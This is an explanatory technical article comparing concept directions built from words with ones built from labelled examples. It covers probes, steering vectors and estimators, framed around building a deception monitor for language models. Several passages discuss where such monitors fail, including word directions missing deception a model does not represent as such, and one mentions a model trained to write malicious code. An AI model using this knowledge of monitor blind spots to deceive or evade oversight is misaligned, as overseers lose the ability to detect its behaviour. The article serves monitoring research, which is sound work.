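# Concept directions from words and from examples: how they are built, how they differ, and which to use for oversight

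## Concept directions and the two ways to specify them

A concept direction is a vector inside a neural network that researchers take to represent a concept, such as deception, happiness or refusal. As a network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers have found that some concepts correspond to particular directions in the space of those numbers. They can measure the activations along such a direction to estimate how strongly the concept is present, or shift the activations along it to change the model's output.

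Suppose a safety team wants a direction for deception so that it can monitor a deployed model. The team can start from the word, by giving the model "deception", a dictionary definition, or an instruction to deceive, and recording the resulting activations. It can also start from examples, such as a few hundred transcripts that reviewers have sorted into deceptive and honest, and compute the direction that separates the two groups. The team will call either result "the deception direction", but the two vectors may differ and may flag different transcripts.

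### Activations, directions and their uses

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) write this as a chain of functions. An embedding layer turns tokens into vectors (lists of numbers), each later block transforms the output of the block before it, and a readout turns the last output into a score for every possible next token. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. Activations have 5,376 entries in Google's Gemma 3 27B, the model used in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), but three are enough for illustration.

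Most current language models are transformers, whose blocks add their outputs to a running vector called the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the residual stream at a given token as the token's embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks so far. Attention blocks consist of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Feed-forward blocks process each token separately. For example, if the embedding is (1, 0, 2), the attention heads together add (0, 1, 0), and a feed-forward block adds (1, 1, −1), then the residual stream is (2, 2, 1).

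The last step is the unembedding, a matrix with one row per token. To score a token, the model multiplies each entry of the token's row by the matching entry of the final activation and adds up the products. If we ignore a normalisation step, a row of (1, 0, 1) for "yes" gives a score of 3, and a row of (0, 1, 0) for "no" gives 2. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total, so with only these two tokens "yes" gets about 73%.

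The vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) is a direction of length 1. The projection of the activation onto it is the same kind of product, 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations, often from this projection. Steering adds the direction to the activation while the model runs. Adding five times the direction gives (5, 6, 1), which raises the projection to 7.8. Both tokens now score 6, so the probability of "yes" drops from 73% to 50%.

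Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The direction above has a cosine of 0.96 with (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a cosine of 0 with (0, 0, 1). Real activation spaces have so many dimensions that unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) report that the cosine of two random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020, for activations of 2,560 to 4,096 entries. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far above chance, though it is still a weak match.

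Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If two deceptive transcripts project to 2.8 and 1.5, and two honest ones to 2.0 and 0.4, the detector ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes that a concept has a direction, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Well-known early evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". This suggests that a single gender vector separates the words in both pairs. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the idea's recent popularity to 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues, and count 2 new papers using the phrase "linear representation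 hypothesis" that year and 447 in 2025.

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) give a reason to expect such structure. In their simplified picture of language, hidden yes-or-no concepts underlie both the context and the next token. The model learns a vector for each context and one for each token, and predicts from the product of the two, as in the toy calculation above. Take two tokens that differ in a single concept, such as "king" and "queen". If the odds between them are the same in every context that leaves the concept open, and the odds between "man" and "woman" match them, then the two difference vectors must be parallel, at least within the part of the space that those contexts span. This condition is demanding, but Jiang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified piece of the training problem, that ordinary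 gradient descent aligns the difference vectors without it.

They still describe the linearity they set out to explain as a mainly empirical observation. Lee and colleagues point out that proofs of this type cover only the last layer, just before the unembedding. Experiments, however, tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network.

Some concepts do not fit on a line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic. A circle needs two dimensions, so the claim that every concept has a single direction is false. The weaker claim that some concepts do is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can say that any counterexample is not one of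 those concepts. Lee and colleagues would rather researchers state the hypothesis for one concept at a time and specify the model, layer and data.

An experiment by Nanda and colleagues bears directly on the choice between words and examples. They trained linear probes on a small model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. The probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy when discs were labelled black or white, but 99% when discs were labelled as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. The board positions were the same, and only the concept that the experimenters chose to label changed. Black or white, the natural choice for a human, worked poorly.

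### What a term means and what it applies to

Philosophers separate the meaning of a term from its extension, the set of things it applies to. For example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" differ in meaning but supposedly apply to the same animals. A safety team can specify a concept through its meaning, using a word or a definition, or through a sample of its extension, using labelled transcripts. The labellers decide where the boundary falls in that sample, and any finite sample fits many meanings. If all the deceptive transcripts come from sales calls and all the honest ones from technical support, "sales talk" fits the labels as well as "deception" does.

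Even for people, a word and a set of examples can pick out different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the dictionary definition of lying, "to make a false statement with the intention to deceive", is both too narrow and too broad. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his captors by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which turns out to be true. His statement is therefore not a lie by the dictionary definition, but it is by the definition most philosophers accept, which requires only that the speaker believe the statement is false. In another of the entry's cases, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him last night. On the standard definition, Mary is trying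 to deceive John without lying. Reviewers who sort transcripts by asking "did the speaker lie?" may well label her answer honest, even though the team wanted to find deception.

What people call a lie varies with whether the statement is true and with how they are asked. Turri and Turri, in *Lying, Fast and Slow*, told participants about speakers who say something they believe to be false, such as an employee who covers for a colleague she thinks is out on a coffee break. When the statement was in fact false, 94% called it a lie. When it happened to be true, 58% did, even though participants had to reflect for at least thirty seconds and expected to justify their answer. In the pair's earlier work, nearly 80% called such accidentally true statements lies in one experiment, but 10% did in another, where the stimuli and response options separated trying to lie from actually lying. Balagopalan,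 Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, also found that annotators label differently when asked a factual question than when asked whether something violates a rule. A set of labelled examples therefore reflects both the concept and how the annotators were asked about it.

A direction fitted to labelled examples can also track something other than what the labels name. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind fitted a "factuality" direction to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each paired with a right and a wrong answer. The direction cleanly separated right from wrong answers on held-out questions. When the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the projections swapped,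 so that false answers fell on the factual side. They suggest that the direction had tracked the answer the model treats as the correct thing to say. In ordinary use that is also the true answer, so the original examples could not be used to distinguish the two.

Adding opposite-day versions of the questions to the training examples produced a more robust direction, but it still reversed during role-played conversations about consciousness or chakras when the questions were on the conversation's topic. Its readings on general questions stayed roughly steady. Perhaps the larger training set still missed some distinction that affects the model. Or perhaps no fixed direction tracks factuality in every context, in which case better labels alone would not help.

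### Examples written from a description

A concept can also be specified with description-generated examples, which combine the word and labelled-set methods. A researcher gives a language model a word or short definition, has it write passages that show the concept and passages that lack it, and computes a direction from the activations on those passages. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to write 64 pairs of passages for each of 58 concepts. The paper dropped one concept, xylophones, because steering with the xylophone vector did not make the model talk about xylophones.

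Building a concept direction from a word alone takes fewer steps. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* does this without using any text that demonstrates the concept. It prompts the model with "Tell me about" and a word, takes the activation at the last token, and subtracts the average activation for 100 unrelated words.

With description-generated examples, the writing model's understanding of the word determines what counts as the concept, and the vector is computed from text. Comparing the resulting direction with others helps explain why they differ. If it differs from the bare word's direction, the recipe is a likely cause, because both start from the same word. If it differs from the direction the same recipe produces from human-labelled transcripts, the likely cause is the texts or a difference in who decided what counts. A risk specific to this method is that a model asked to illustrate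 deception may write blatant lies and few answers like Mary's.

### Three questions about agreement

A word-derived direction and an example-derived direction can agree by pointing the same way, by detecting the same cases, or by changing behaviour similarly when used for steering. They can agree in one of these ways but not another, and a team that wants a monitor cares mostly about detection.

The easiest way to compare the two kinds of vector is to measure the angle between them. *Steerable by Design* (2026) turned a one-sentence description of a concept into a vector by matching the sentence against text descriptions of a model's internal units. The cosine between this vector and one fitted to examples of the same concept was 0.03. Training an encoder on other concepts to correct the match raised the cosine to 0.41, which is a real resemblance, though the vectors were still about 66 degrees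 apart.

Comparing a probe with a steering vector by cosine also assumes a particular choice of units for the activations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the two are different mathematical objects, even though both are stored as lists of the same length. Suppose both are (1, 1) in a two-dimensional space, so their cosine is 1. If the units change so that the first entry of every activation doubles, the steering vector becomes (2, 1) because it is a displacement, while the probe must become (0.5, 1) to keep giving the same scores. Their cosine is now 0.8, though the model has not changed.

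Two directions can give the same detection scores even if they point in different ways. If the second and third entries of an activation are equal in every test case, the perpendicular directions (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give identical scores. Their scores differ only in cases where those entries differ. The method used to compute a direction also affects detection, even when the labels stay the same. Sadeghi and Becker computed a range of directions in three models from the same labelled texts on truthfulness and sentiment. The best detectors, which account for how widely examples of one class vary, reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The plain difference in means, which is the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones, reached 0.60 to 0.89.

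The ranking changed for steering. On truthfulness, the setting with the best or near-best detection moved the models' answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference in means did, at equal disturbance to unrelated text. On sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference in means. In a more extreme case from *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a difference in means separated questions about invented entities from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Steering with this direction made the model refuse less and fabricate more, the reverse of the intended effect. A direction can detect well but steer poorly because, as Lee and colleagues point out, information can be readable in an activation without the rest of the network using it to produce the output.

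Vectors that point in different directions can also have similar effects on behaviour, though the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Nguyen and colleagues planted hints towards wrong answers in multiple-choice questions and steered three models to mention the hint in their written reasoning. Two of their recipes averaged activations over examples, and the other two searched for a vector that made chosen sentences likely. On one question set, MMLU, all four recipes raised the rate of mentions in Gemma-3 12B by 24 to 28 percentage points. The searched-for vectors were almost perpendicular to the averaged ones, with cosines between -0.04 and 0.04. But they measured those angles on another question set, GPQA, where the averaged vector for the same hint raised the rate in that model by only about 6 points. In the two smaller models, steering had little effect on most tests, and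 vectors with little effect will produce similar behaviour whatever their direction.

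## Building a direction from a word or description

Researchers have four main ways to turn a word into a vector: contrasting words in the model's output vocabulary, recording the activation on the word itself, recording activations while the model follows an instruction, or training a separate network that maps descriptions to vectors. The choice of method affects how closely the resulting direction matches one built from examples.

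### Contrasting words in the output vocabulary

The unembedding has a row vector for every token, but the row for "happy" is a poor happiness direction on its own, partly because where it points is arbitrary. Adding the same vector to every row would change where the "happy" row points without changing the model's behavior. All the scores for a given activation would shift by the same amount, and probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. The row also reflects everything else that makes the token likely, such as its being an English adjective in lower case.

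Subtracting one row from another removes anything common to all rows, along with whatever the two words share. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from pairs of words that differ in a single respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". If u(t) is the row for token t, and there are n pairs (aᵢ, bᵢ), the direction is

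d = (1/n) Σ [u(bᵢ) − u(aᵢ)].

The average difference across word pairs equals the average row of the second words minus the average row of the first words. Averaging over many pairs also reduces the effect of anything specific to one pair.

They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including 22 relations from an analogy test set and four pairs of languages. For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the difference between the two left-out words pointed the same way. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, these differences aligned with the direction much more closely than differences between random words did.

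The resulting direction can serve as a probe without any labelled texts. Park and colleagues prove that if every word pair differs exactly along d, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are proportional to the projection of the final activation onto d, with a constant that can differ for each pair. In their experiments, a direction built from French words and their Spanish translations separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, which the male-to-female direction could not do.

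Word pairs may have an advantage over examples. If the French texts in a dataset were mostly about men, a probe trained on them could treat maleness as a sign of French. Park and colleagues point out that a direction built from translation pairs would not pick up this correlation. Well-matched pairs also avoid the "sales talk" problem that affects labelled transcripts.

Steering also requires multiplying d by the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, a correction that follows from the causal inner product. After the text "Long live the", adding the corrected male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. In a related test, adding the same vector left the choice between "king" and "King" unchanged.

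A pair of words can differ in more ways than intended. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, note that "king" and "queen" also differ in their first letter and in their rank in a deck of cards. Adding the pair "man" and "woman" helps because the two pairs share only the difference in gender.

Truthfulness is harder because it has no suitable token pairs. "The earth is flat" is untrue, but no single token in it is untruthful. A researcher could subtract the row for "false" from the row for "true", but the result would measure how much more likely the model is to write "true" than "false". A model about to write "true" in "It is true that the earth is flat" would score high, even though the statement is false.

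Other concepts, such as "animal", have no opposite. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) estimates a vector for membership in a concept without using an opposing set. It takes the words that WordNet, a lexical database, lists under the concept, and estimates the vector from 70% of their rows in the unembedding of Google's Gemma. This method still requires a list of words that belong to the concept. Such a list exists for animals, with words like "dog" and "horse", but there is no comparable list of words that are deceptive wherever they occur.

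Unembedding rows also fit the last layer best, because earlier layers may store the same information along different directions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the activation alters the final-layer activations at that token and later ones, then average the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. The corrected direction for token t at that layer is u(t)J. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the corrected and plain directions agreed closely in the last several layers. In earlier layers, the corrected directions gave readable results where the plain ones did not, except in the first third of the network, where both were mostly noise.

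The correction may not help in every model. A LessWrong post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that plain rows did better than corrected ones at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Both models are far smaller and older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could explain the difference.

### Recording the activation on a word

The second recipe, which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses, starts from the activation on the word itself. If a(w) is the activation for word w at a chosen layer, and b₁ to bₘ are unrelated baseline words, the direction is

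v(w) = a(w) − (1/m) Σ a(bⱼ).

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) build directions from words in Gemma 3 4B. They give the model a word or short phrase, such as "Jupiter" or "San Francisco", as the whole user message. They then average the activations over its tokens and subtract the average for 100 baseline words, which range from "gondola" to "knowledge". Without the subtraction, any two words would look similar because all activations share a large common component.

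Wybitul and colleagues adapted the method from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey uses the "Tell me about" prompt described earlier and reads the activation at its end, just before the model's reply. Wybitul and colleagues wanted to study early layers, where information about a word is mainly on the word's own tokens because the model has not yet moved it to later ones. The two versions may therefore give different vectors for the same word in the same model.

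Lindsey added these vectors to the activations of Claude models. As the strength increased, Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned the vector's concept more often when answering unrelated yes-or-no questions. Too much strength impaired the model, which reported seeing a faint speck of dust when given the "dust" vector and often produced garbled output at very high strengths.

Reversing such a vector does not produce the opposite concept. The baseline is an average of unrelated words, so the reverse of "dust" has no obvious meaning, whereas the reverse of a male-to-female direction runs from female to male. When Lindsey injected reversed vectors and asked the model what it noticed, the answers had no discernible pattern and included "mirror" and "Pennsylvania".

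### The two recipes on one concept

Suppose vectors have three entries and the unembedding rows are (2, 3, 1) for "happy", (2, 3, −1) for "glad", (−1, 3, 1) for "sad" and (−1, 3, −1) for "upset". The rows for "happy" and "sad" have a cosine of 0.64 even though the words are opposites, mainly because every row has a 3 in the middle. The first recipe averages the happy words to (2, 3, 0) and the sad words to (−1, 3, 0). Subtracting the sad average from the happy one gives (3, 0, 0).

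As an example of the second recipe, suppose the final-layer activation is (3, 2, 6) for "happy", and the only baseline words are "gondola", at (0, 2, 4), and "knowledge", at (2, 0, 4). The activations for "happy" and "gondola" have a cosine of 0.89. Subtracting the baseline average, (1, 1, 4), leaves (2, 1, 2) for "happy" and (−1, 1, 0) for "gondola", which have a cosine of −0.24.

The two happiness directions, (3, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 2), have a cosine similarity of 0.67. They differ because "happy" is unlike "gondola" and "knowledge" in more than mood. For example, "happy" describes a feeling. "Sad" also describes a feeling, so it partly matches the second direction. If the activation for "sad" is (−1, 2, 6), subtracting the baseline gives (−2, 1, 2). This projects to −2 on the first direction but to 0.33 on the second, so the second direction places "sad" slightly on the happy side of the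 average word.

In a real model, the two recipes can differ much more. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* took "Tell me about" vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approximated each with the best combination it found of 16 Jacobian-lens word directions. The approximation typically captured only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.25 between the two.

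That small part still had most of the influence on what the model said. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the vector for the item it had chosen with the vector for another. When they swapped only the part that the word directions captured, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder, rescaled to the same size, did so in 5%. Using word directions alone did so in 88%. Much of a vector recorded on a word thus has little to do with how likely the model is to say that word. Some of it could still help detect the concept, but this experiment did not test that.

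### Ambiguous words and phrases

The activation on a word reflects its spelling as well as its meaning. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau used activations from Llama-2 7B to solve analogies between countries and their capitals. They put "She travelled to" before each name so that the model would read a word like "Turkey" as a place. Raw activations still gave the right answer only about half the time. When the researchers transformed the activations using the weights of attention heads that copy meanings, accuracy rose to roughly what the model achieves when asked directly. For analogies between word forms, such as "code" and "coding", a transformation based on heads that copy text verbatim raised accuracy from about 30% to 80%.

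Phrases are a problem mainly for the first recipe, because the unembedding has rows only for single tokens. "Black hole" and "black coffee" begin with the same token, so using only the row for "black" gives both phrases the same direction. Averaging the rows for "black" and "hole" ignores word order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector.

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) measured how much is lost when a word's direction is built from its pieces. They took 500 words that are single tokens in five models and split each in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port". They then built a vector from the pieces and checked which of the 500 original word directions it most resembled. Averaging the directions of the two pieces identified the right word in 23 to 67% of cases, depending on the model.

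The paper's own method prompts the model to remember the concept, then adds the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris" and reads the activations on that sentence. It identified the right word in 98 to 99.8% of cases. This test favours the method, which was tuned on other words to agree with single-token directions. The result still shows that a model can combine the pieces of a word into something close to the vector for the whole word.

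### Mentioning a concept and displaying it

A direction built from the word "deception" may respond to text that mentions deception without being deceptive, such as a dictionary entry, and miss deceptive text that doesn't mention it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows this gap for verb tense. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in the past tense and asked it to predict the next word. It chose a word that fitted the tense, but "past" was never among the ten highest-scoring word directions at any token of the passage. They also asked it when the events in the same passage took place, and this time "past" did appear among the ten. The model used the tense in both cases, but the direction for "past" scored high only when the question called for naming the tense.

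Word directions can still detect some behaviour that a model does not disclose. The same researchers found that the directions for "secretly" and "trick" scored highly in a model trained to write malicious code. Perhaps these directions respond when a model represents its behaviour in terms it could report. If so, a monitor built on them would be more likely to catch deliberate deception than a misleading habit that the model does not represent as deception.

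A researcher can also build the direction from text that displays the concept, even if the text never names it. To make an "all caps" vector, Lindsey recorded activations on a prompt containing text in capital letters and subtracted the activations on a control prompt. When he injected the vector, Claude Opus 4.1 described it as related to loudness or shouting.

### Recording activations under an instruction

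An instruction can lead the model to display the concept itself. The researcher gives the model the same request under opposite instructions, such as "answer truthfully" and "answer untruthfully", and averages the differences between the activations:

v = (1/k) Σ [a(pᵢ⁺) − a(pᵢ⁻)].

Here pᵢ⁺ and pᵢ⁻ are the two versions of the i-th prompt, and k is the number of pairs. A definition can replace the instruction, paired with a neutral text of similar length. Instructions can also be used to build function vectors, which make a model carry out a task.

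Nguyen and Leng suggest rescaling every difference to length 1 before averaging, so that a few large ones do not dominate the average. If two prompts give differences of (4, 0) and (0, 1), the plain average is (2, 0.5), which points almost the same way as the first difference. The rescaled average is (0.5, 0.5), which gives both prompts equal weight. Nguyen and Leng show that this method gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true direction if the rescaled differences scatter evenly around it.

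Instructions change activations in the expected way. Lindsey asked Claude models to write out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". While they wrote, their activations resembled the vector for that word more than usual. The resemblance also increased, though by less, when he told the models not to think about the word.

When a model is told to think about a concept, its activations also contain traces of the instruction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The highest-scoring words included "orange" and sometimes "lemon", but also "thinking", "focused" and "imagery". A direction built from this prompt alone would partly represent the act of concentrating. Subtracting activations for "concentrate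 on cars" would remove most of the concentration component, because both prompts ask for concentration.

Subtracting activations for "ignore citrus fruits" would be riskier because it could remove much of the concept. The researchers found that instructions to ignore a concept activated it somewhat, and that merely mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. The model may also not follow the instruction. For example, a model told to deceive may refuse or treat the request as play-acting, and the resulting direction would then partly represent refusal or pretence.

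### Training a network to produce the vector

The fourth recipe trains a second network to turn a description into a vector. The encoder in *Steerable by Design* works this way, and text encoders that share a space with images also learn where to place a phrase. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained such a network on a large scale to steer the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models.

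HyperSteer starts as a copy of the model it will steer, with some later layers removed in its best version. It reads a description s, such as "references to legal terminology", and a small feed-forward network (MLP) turns its last activation on the description into a steering vector:

Δ = MLP(h(s)).

The best version of HyperSteer takes both the description and the steered model's activations on the user's request as input, so the vector Δ changes with each request. A simpler version takes only the description and produces a single vector for it.

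During training, the researchers add Δ to the steered model's activations at layer 20 and compare the model's output with a target answer that expresses the concept. They adjust HyperSteer to make the target more likely, without changing the steered model's weights. The training set has about 16,000 descriptions, each paired with 72 requests and target answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, for over a million examples in total. After training, a user can get a vector for a new description without supplying examples. But HyperSteer learned what descriptions mean from its training examples, and GPT-4o-mini's answers determined what counted as expressing each concept.

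Sun and colleagues tested HyperSteer on 500 descriptions that were not in its training data. GPT-4o-mini gave each of the steered model's answers three grades from 0 to 2, for addressing the request, expressing the concept and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer graded 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The table compares HyperSteer with plain prompting, which gives the model the concept as a written instruction, and with two kinds of vector computed from examples. One of these, ReFT-r1, is trained both to detect the concept and to steer the model towards it.

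| Method | Input for each tested concept | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | Description | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, new vector for each request | Description | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| HyperSteer, one vector per description | Description | 0.373 | 0.633 |
| ReFT-r1 | Examples | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | Examples | 0.178 | 0.322 |

The best version of HyperSteer scored higher than both example-trained vectors on concepts that were not in its training data, but lower than prompting. The example-trained vectors were tested on a different set of 500 concepts, which probably matters little because prompting scored about the same on both sets.

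The one-vector version is more useful for comparing words with examples because it produces a concept direction in the usual sense. It beat the difference in means in both models, but it fell well short of ReFT-r1 in the smaller model and tied with it in the larger one. HyperSteer's advantage over ReFT-r1 therefore comes largely from adapting the vector to each request, which a fixed direction cannot do.

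These results cover only steering. Sun and colleagues left out the benchmark's negative examples, which are used to train and test detectors, so the scores do not measure whether a generated vector would work in a monitor. The descriptions come from automatic labels for features of the model's activations, and HyperSteer would learn the wrong meaning from a wrong label in its training data. Many of the descriptions concern simple properties of text, such as mathematical notation or references to Java interfaces, so a request for "deception" would be a harder test.

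A later comparison of 23 methods, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), also found that HyperSteer did worse than prompting. The researchers trained the steering methods on examples of the concepts they tested. On 50 concepts in Gemma-2 2B, HyperSteer raised the expression of the concept by 0.79 points out of 2, compared with 0.96 for prompting and 0.31 for the difference in means. It also reduced the relevance of answers to the request by 0.34 points, compared with 0.11 for prompting. On requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, HyperSteer kept 57% of its overall improvement in English, while prompting kept all of its improvement.

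## Building a direction from labelled examples

To build a direction from examples, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model and records one activation for each text, usually taken from the last token or averaged over many tokens. This gives two sets of activations, one from texts that show the concept and one from texts that lack it. The researcher then uses a rule, which statisticians call an estimator, to turn the two sets into a single vector. Different estimators can produce different directions from the same texts and labels.

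### Four estimators

The simplest estimator is the difference in means. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations on the positive and negative examples, it is

v = μ₊ − μ₋.

This formula ignores how widely the examples vary around their averages. A linear classifier takes that variation into account. It scores an activation a as w·a + b, and training adjusts w and b until positive examples tend to score above zero and negative ones below. Logistic regression does this by minimising

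Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·aᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The first term penalises examples that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or close to it, and the second keeps w short. Linear discriminant analysis gets a similar direction from a formula:

w = C⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Here C is the covariance matrix within each class, which records how much each entry of the activation varies and which entries vary together. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression approaches this direction as the number of examples grows.

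The penalty λ matters because activations often have more entries than there are training examples. Then infinitely many directions typically separate those examples perfectly, and the penalty determines which one training produces. Nguyen and colleagues trained penalised probes to detect whether a model's written reasoning mentioned a hint, using roughly 260 to 1,100 examples and activations of 2,560 to 4,096 entries. Every probe had an AUROC of 1.00 on its training examples. On held-out GPQA questions, the probes for single hints reached only 0.61 to 0.70, even though the researchers picked the best layer using those same questions.

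The third estimator needs examples in pairs, such as an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question. If dᵢ = a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻) is the difference within pair i, the first principal component of the differences is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

Σ (v·dᵢ)².

The first principal component of the differences between paired examples is the direction v along which the pairs differ most. The method squares the differences along v, which removes their sign, so v and −v fit equally well and the researcher has to use the labels to choose between them. Some versions subtract the average difference first, which discards what the difference in means measures.

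The fourth estimator searches for a vector that changes the model's output. The researcher picks prompts xᵢ and target texts yᵢ, adds v to the activations, and uses gradient descent to maximise

Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, v),

the log-probability of the targets. Nguyen and colleagues started from a vector of length 1, capped the length at 5 and took at most 20 steps. This method needs no negative examples, but nothing in the formula favours a vector that can also detect the concept.

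### Three directions from one dataset

Suppose activations have two entries, and positive examples exceed negative ones by (1, 0) on average. Within each class, both entries have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, so a text with a high first entry usually has a high second entry too:

C = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]].

The difference in means is (1, 0). The inverse of C is proportional to [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]], so the linear discriminant is proportional to (1, −0.9). The angle between the two directions is about 42 degrees (cosine 1/√1.81 ≈ 0.74).

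The discriminant gives the second entry a negative weight even though that entry has the same average in both classes. Perhaps both entries are high in long transcripts. A high first entry could then mean that a transcript is deceptive or just long. Subtracting most of the second entry removes the effect of length.

If the researcher pairs positive and negative examples at random, the differences vary most along a direction in which both entries rise together, so the principal component tilts the other way and is proportional to (1, 0.76). The table shows how well each direction would detect the concept if both classes followed normal distributions.

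| Estimator | Direction | Cosine with difference in means | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.76 |
| Linear discriminant | (1, −0.9) | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| First principal component | (1, 0.76) | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The discriminant and the principal component have a cosine of only 0.19, though both come from the same labels.

Better-matched pairs or a stronger penalty would bring the three directions closer together. If better matching removed nine tenths of the variance in the pairs' differences, the principal component's cosine with the difference in means would rise to 0.99. Adding a penalty of 1 to each diagonal entry of C, a common safeguard when examples are few, changes the discriminant to (2, −0.9) and raises its cosine with the difference in means to 0.91.

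The best detector here, (1, −0.9), would be an odd choice for steering, because adding it raises the first entry while lowering the second, a combination that real texts rarely produce. Adding the difference in means, (1, 0), moves the average negative example onto the average positive one. This may help explain why the best truthfulness detectors in Sadeghi and Becker's study steered less than the difference in means did.

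### Disagreement in real models

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, compared two estimators on the same prompts. They wrote 50 contrasting pairs for each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) and used the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One estimator was the difference in means. The other was the first principal component of the activations themselves, which is the direction in which they vary most across all the prompts, so it is even less tied to the labels than the paired version.

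The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. The researchers then steered with each vector and used classifiers to score the trait in the outputs. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. It was below 0.27 in all ten cases, and an effect below 0.2 is usually considered negligible.

They explain this with a short argument. For a small enough push, adding v to an activation changes the output scores by about Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive the scores are to each entry. If some vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

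J(v + v₀) = Jv.

Adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves the steering effect unchanged, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone which of these infinitely many vectors represents the concept.

The argument is sound where such a v₀ exists, but the experiments support it less than the paper suggests. Each Cohen's d compares the outputs steered by the two vectors, so it would also be small if neither vector changed the trait much. The most striking case, a cosine of −0.54 for sentiment in Llama, depends partly on the arbitrary sign of a principal component.

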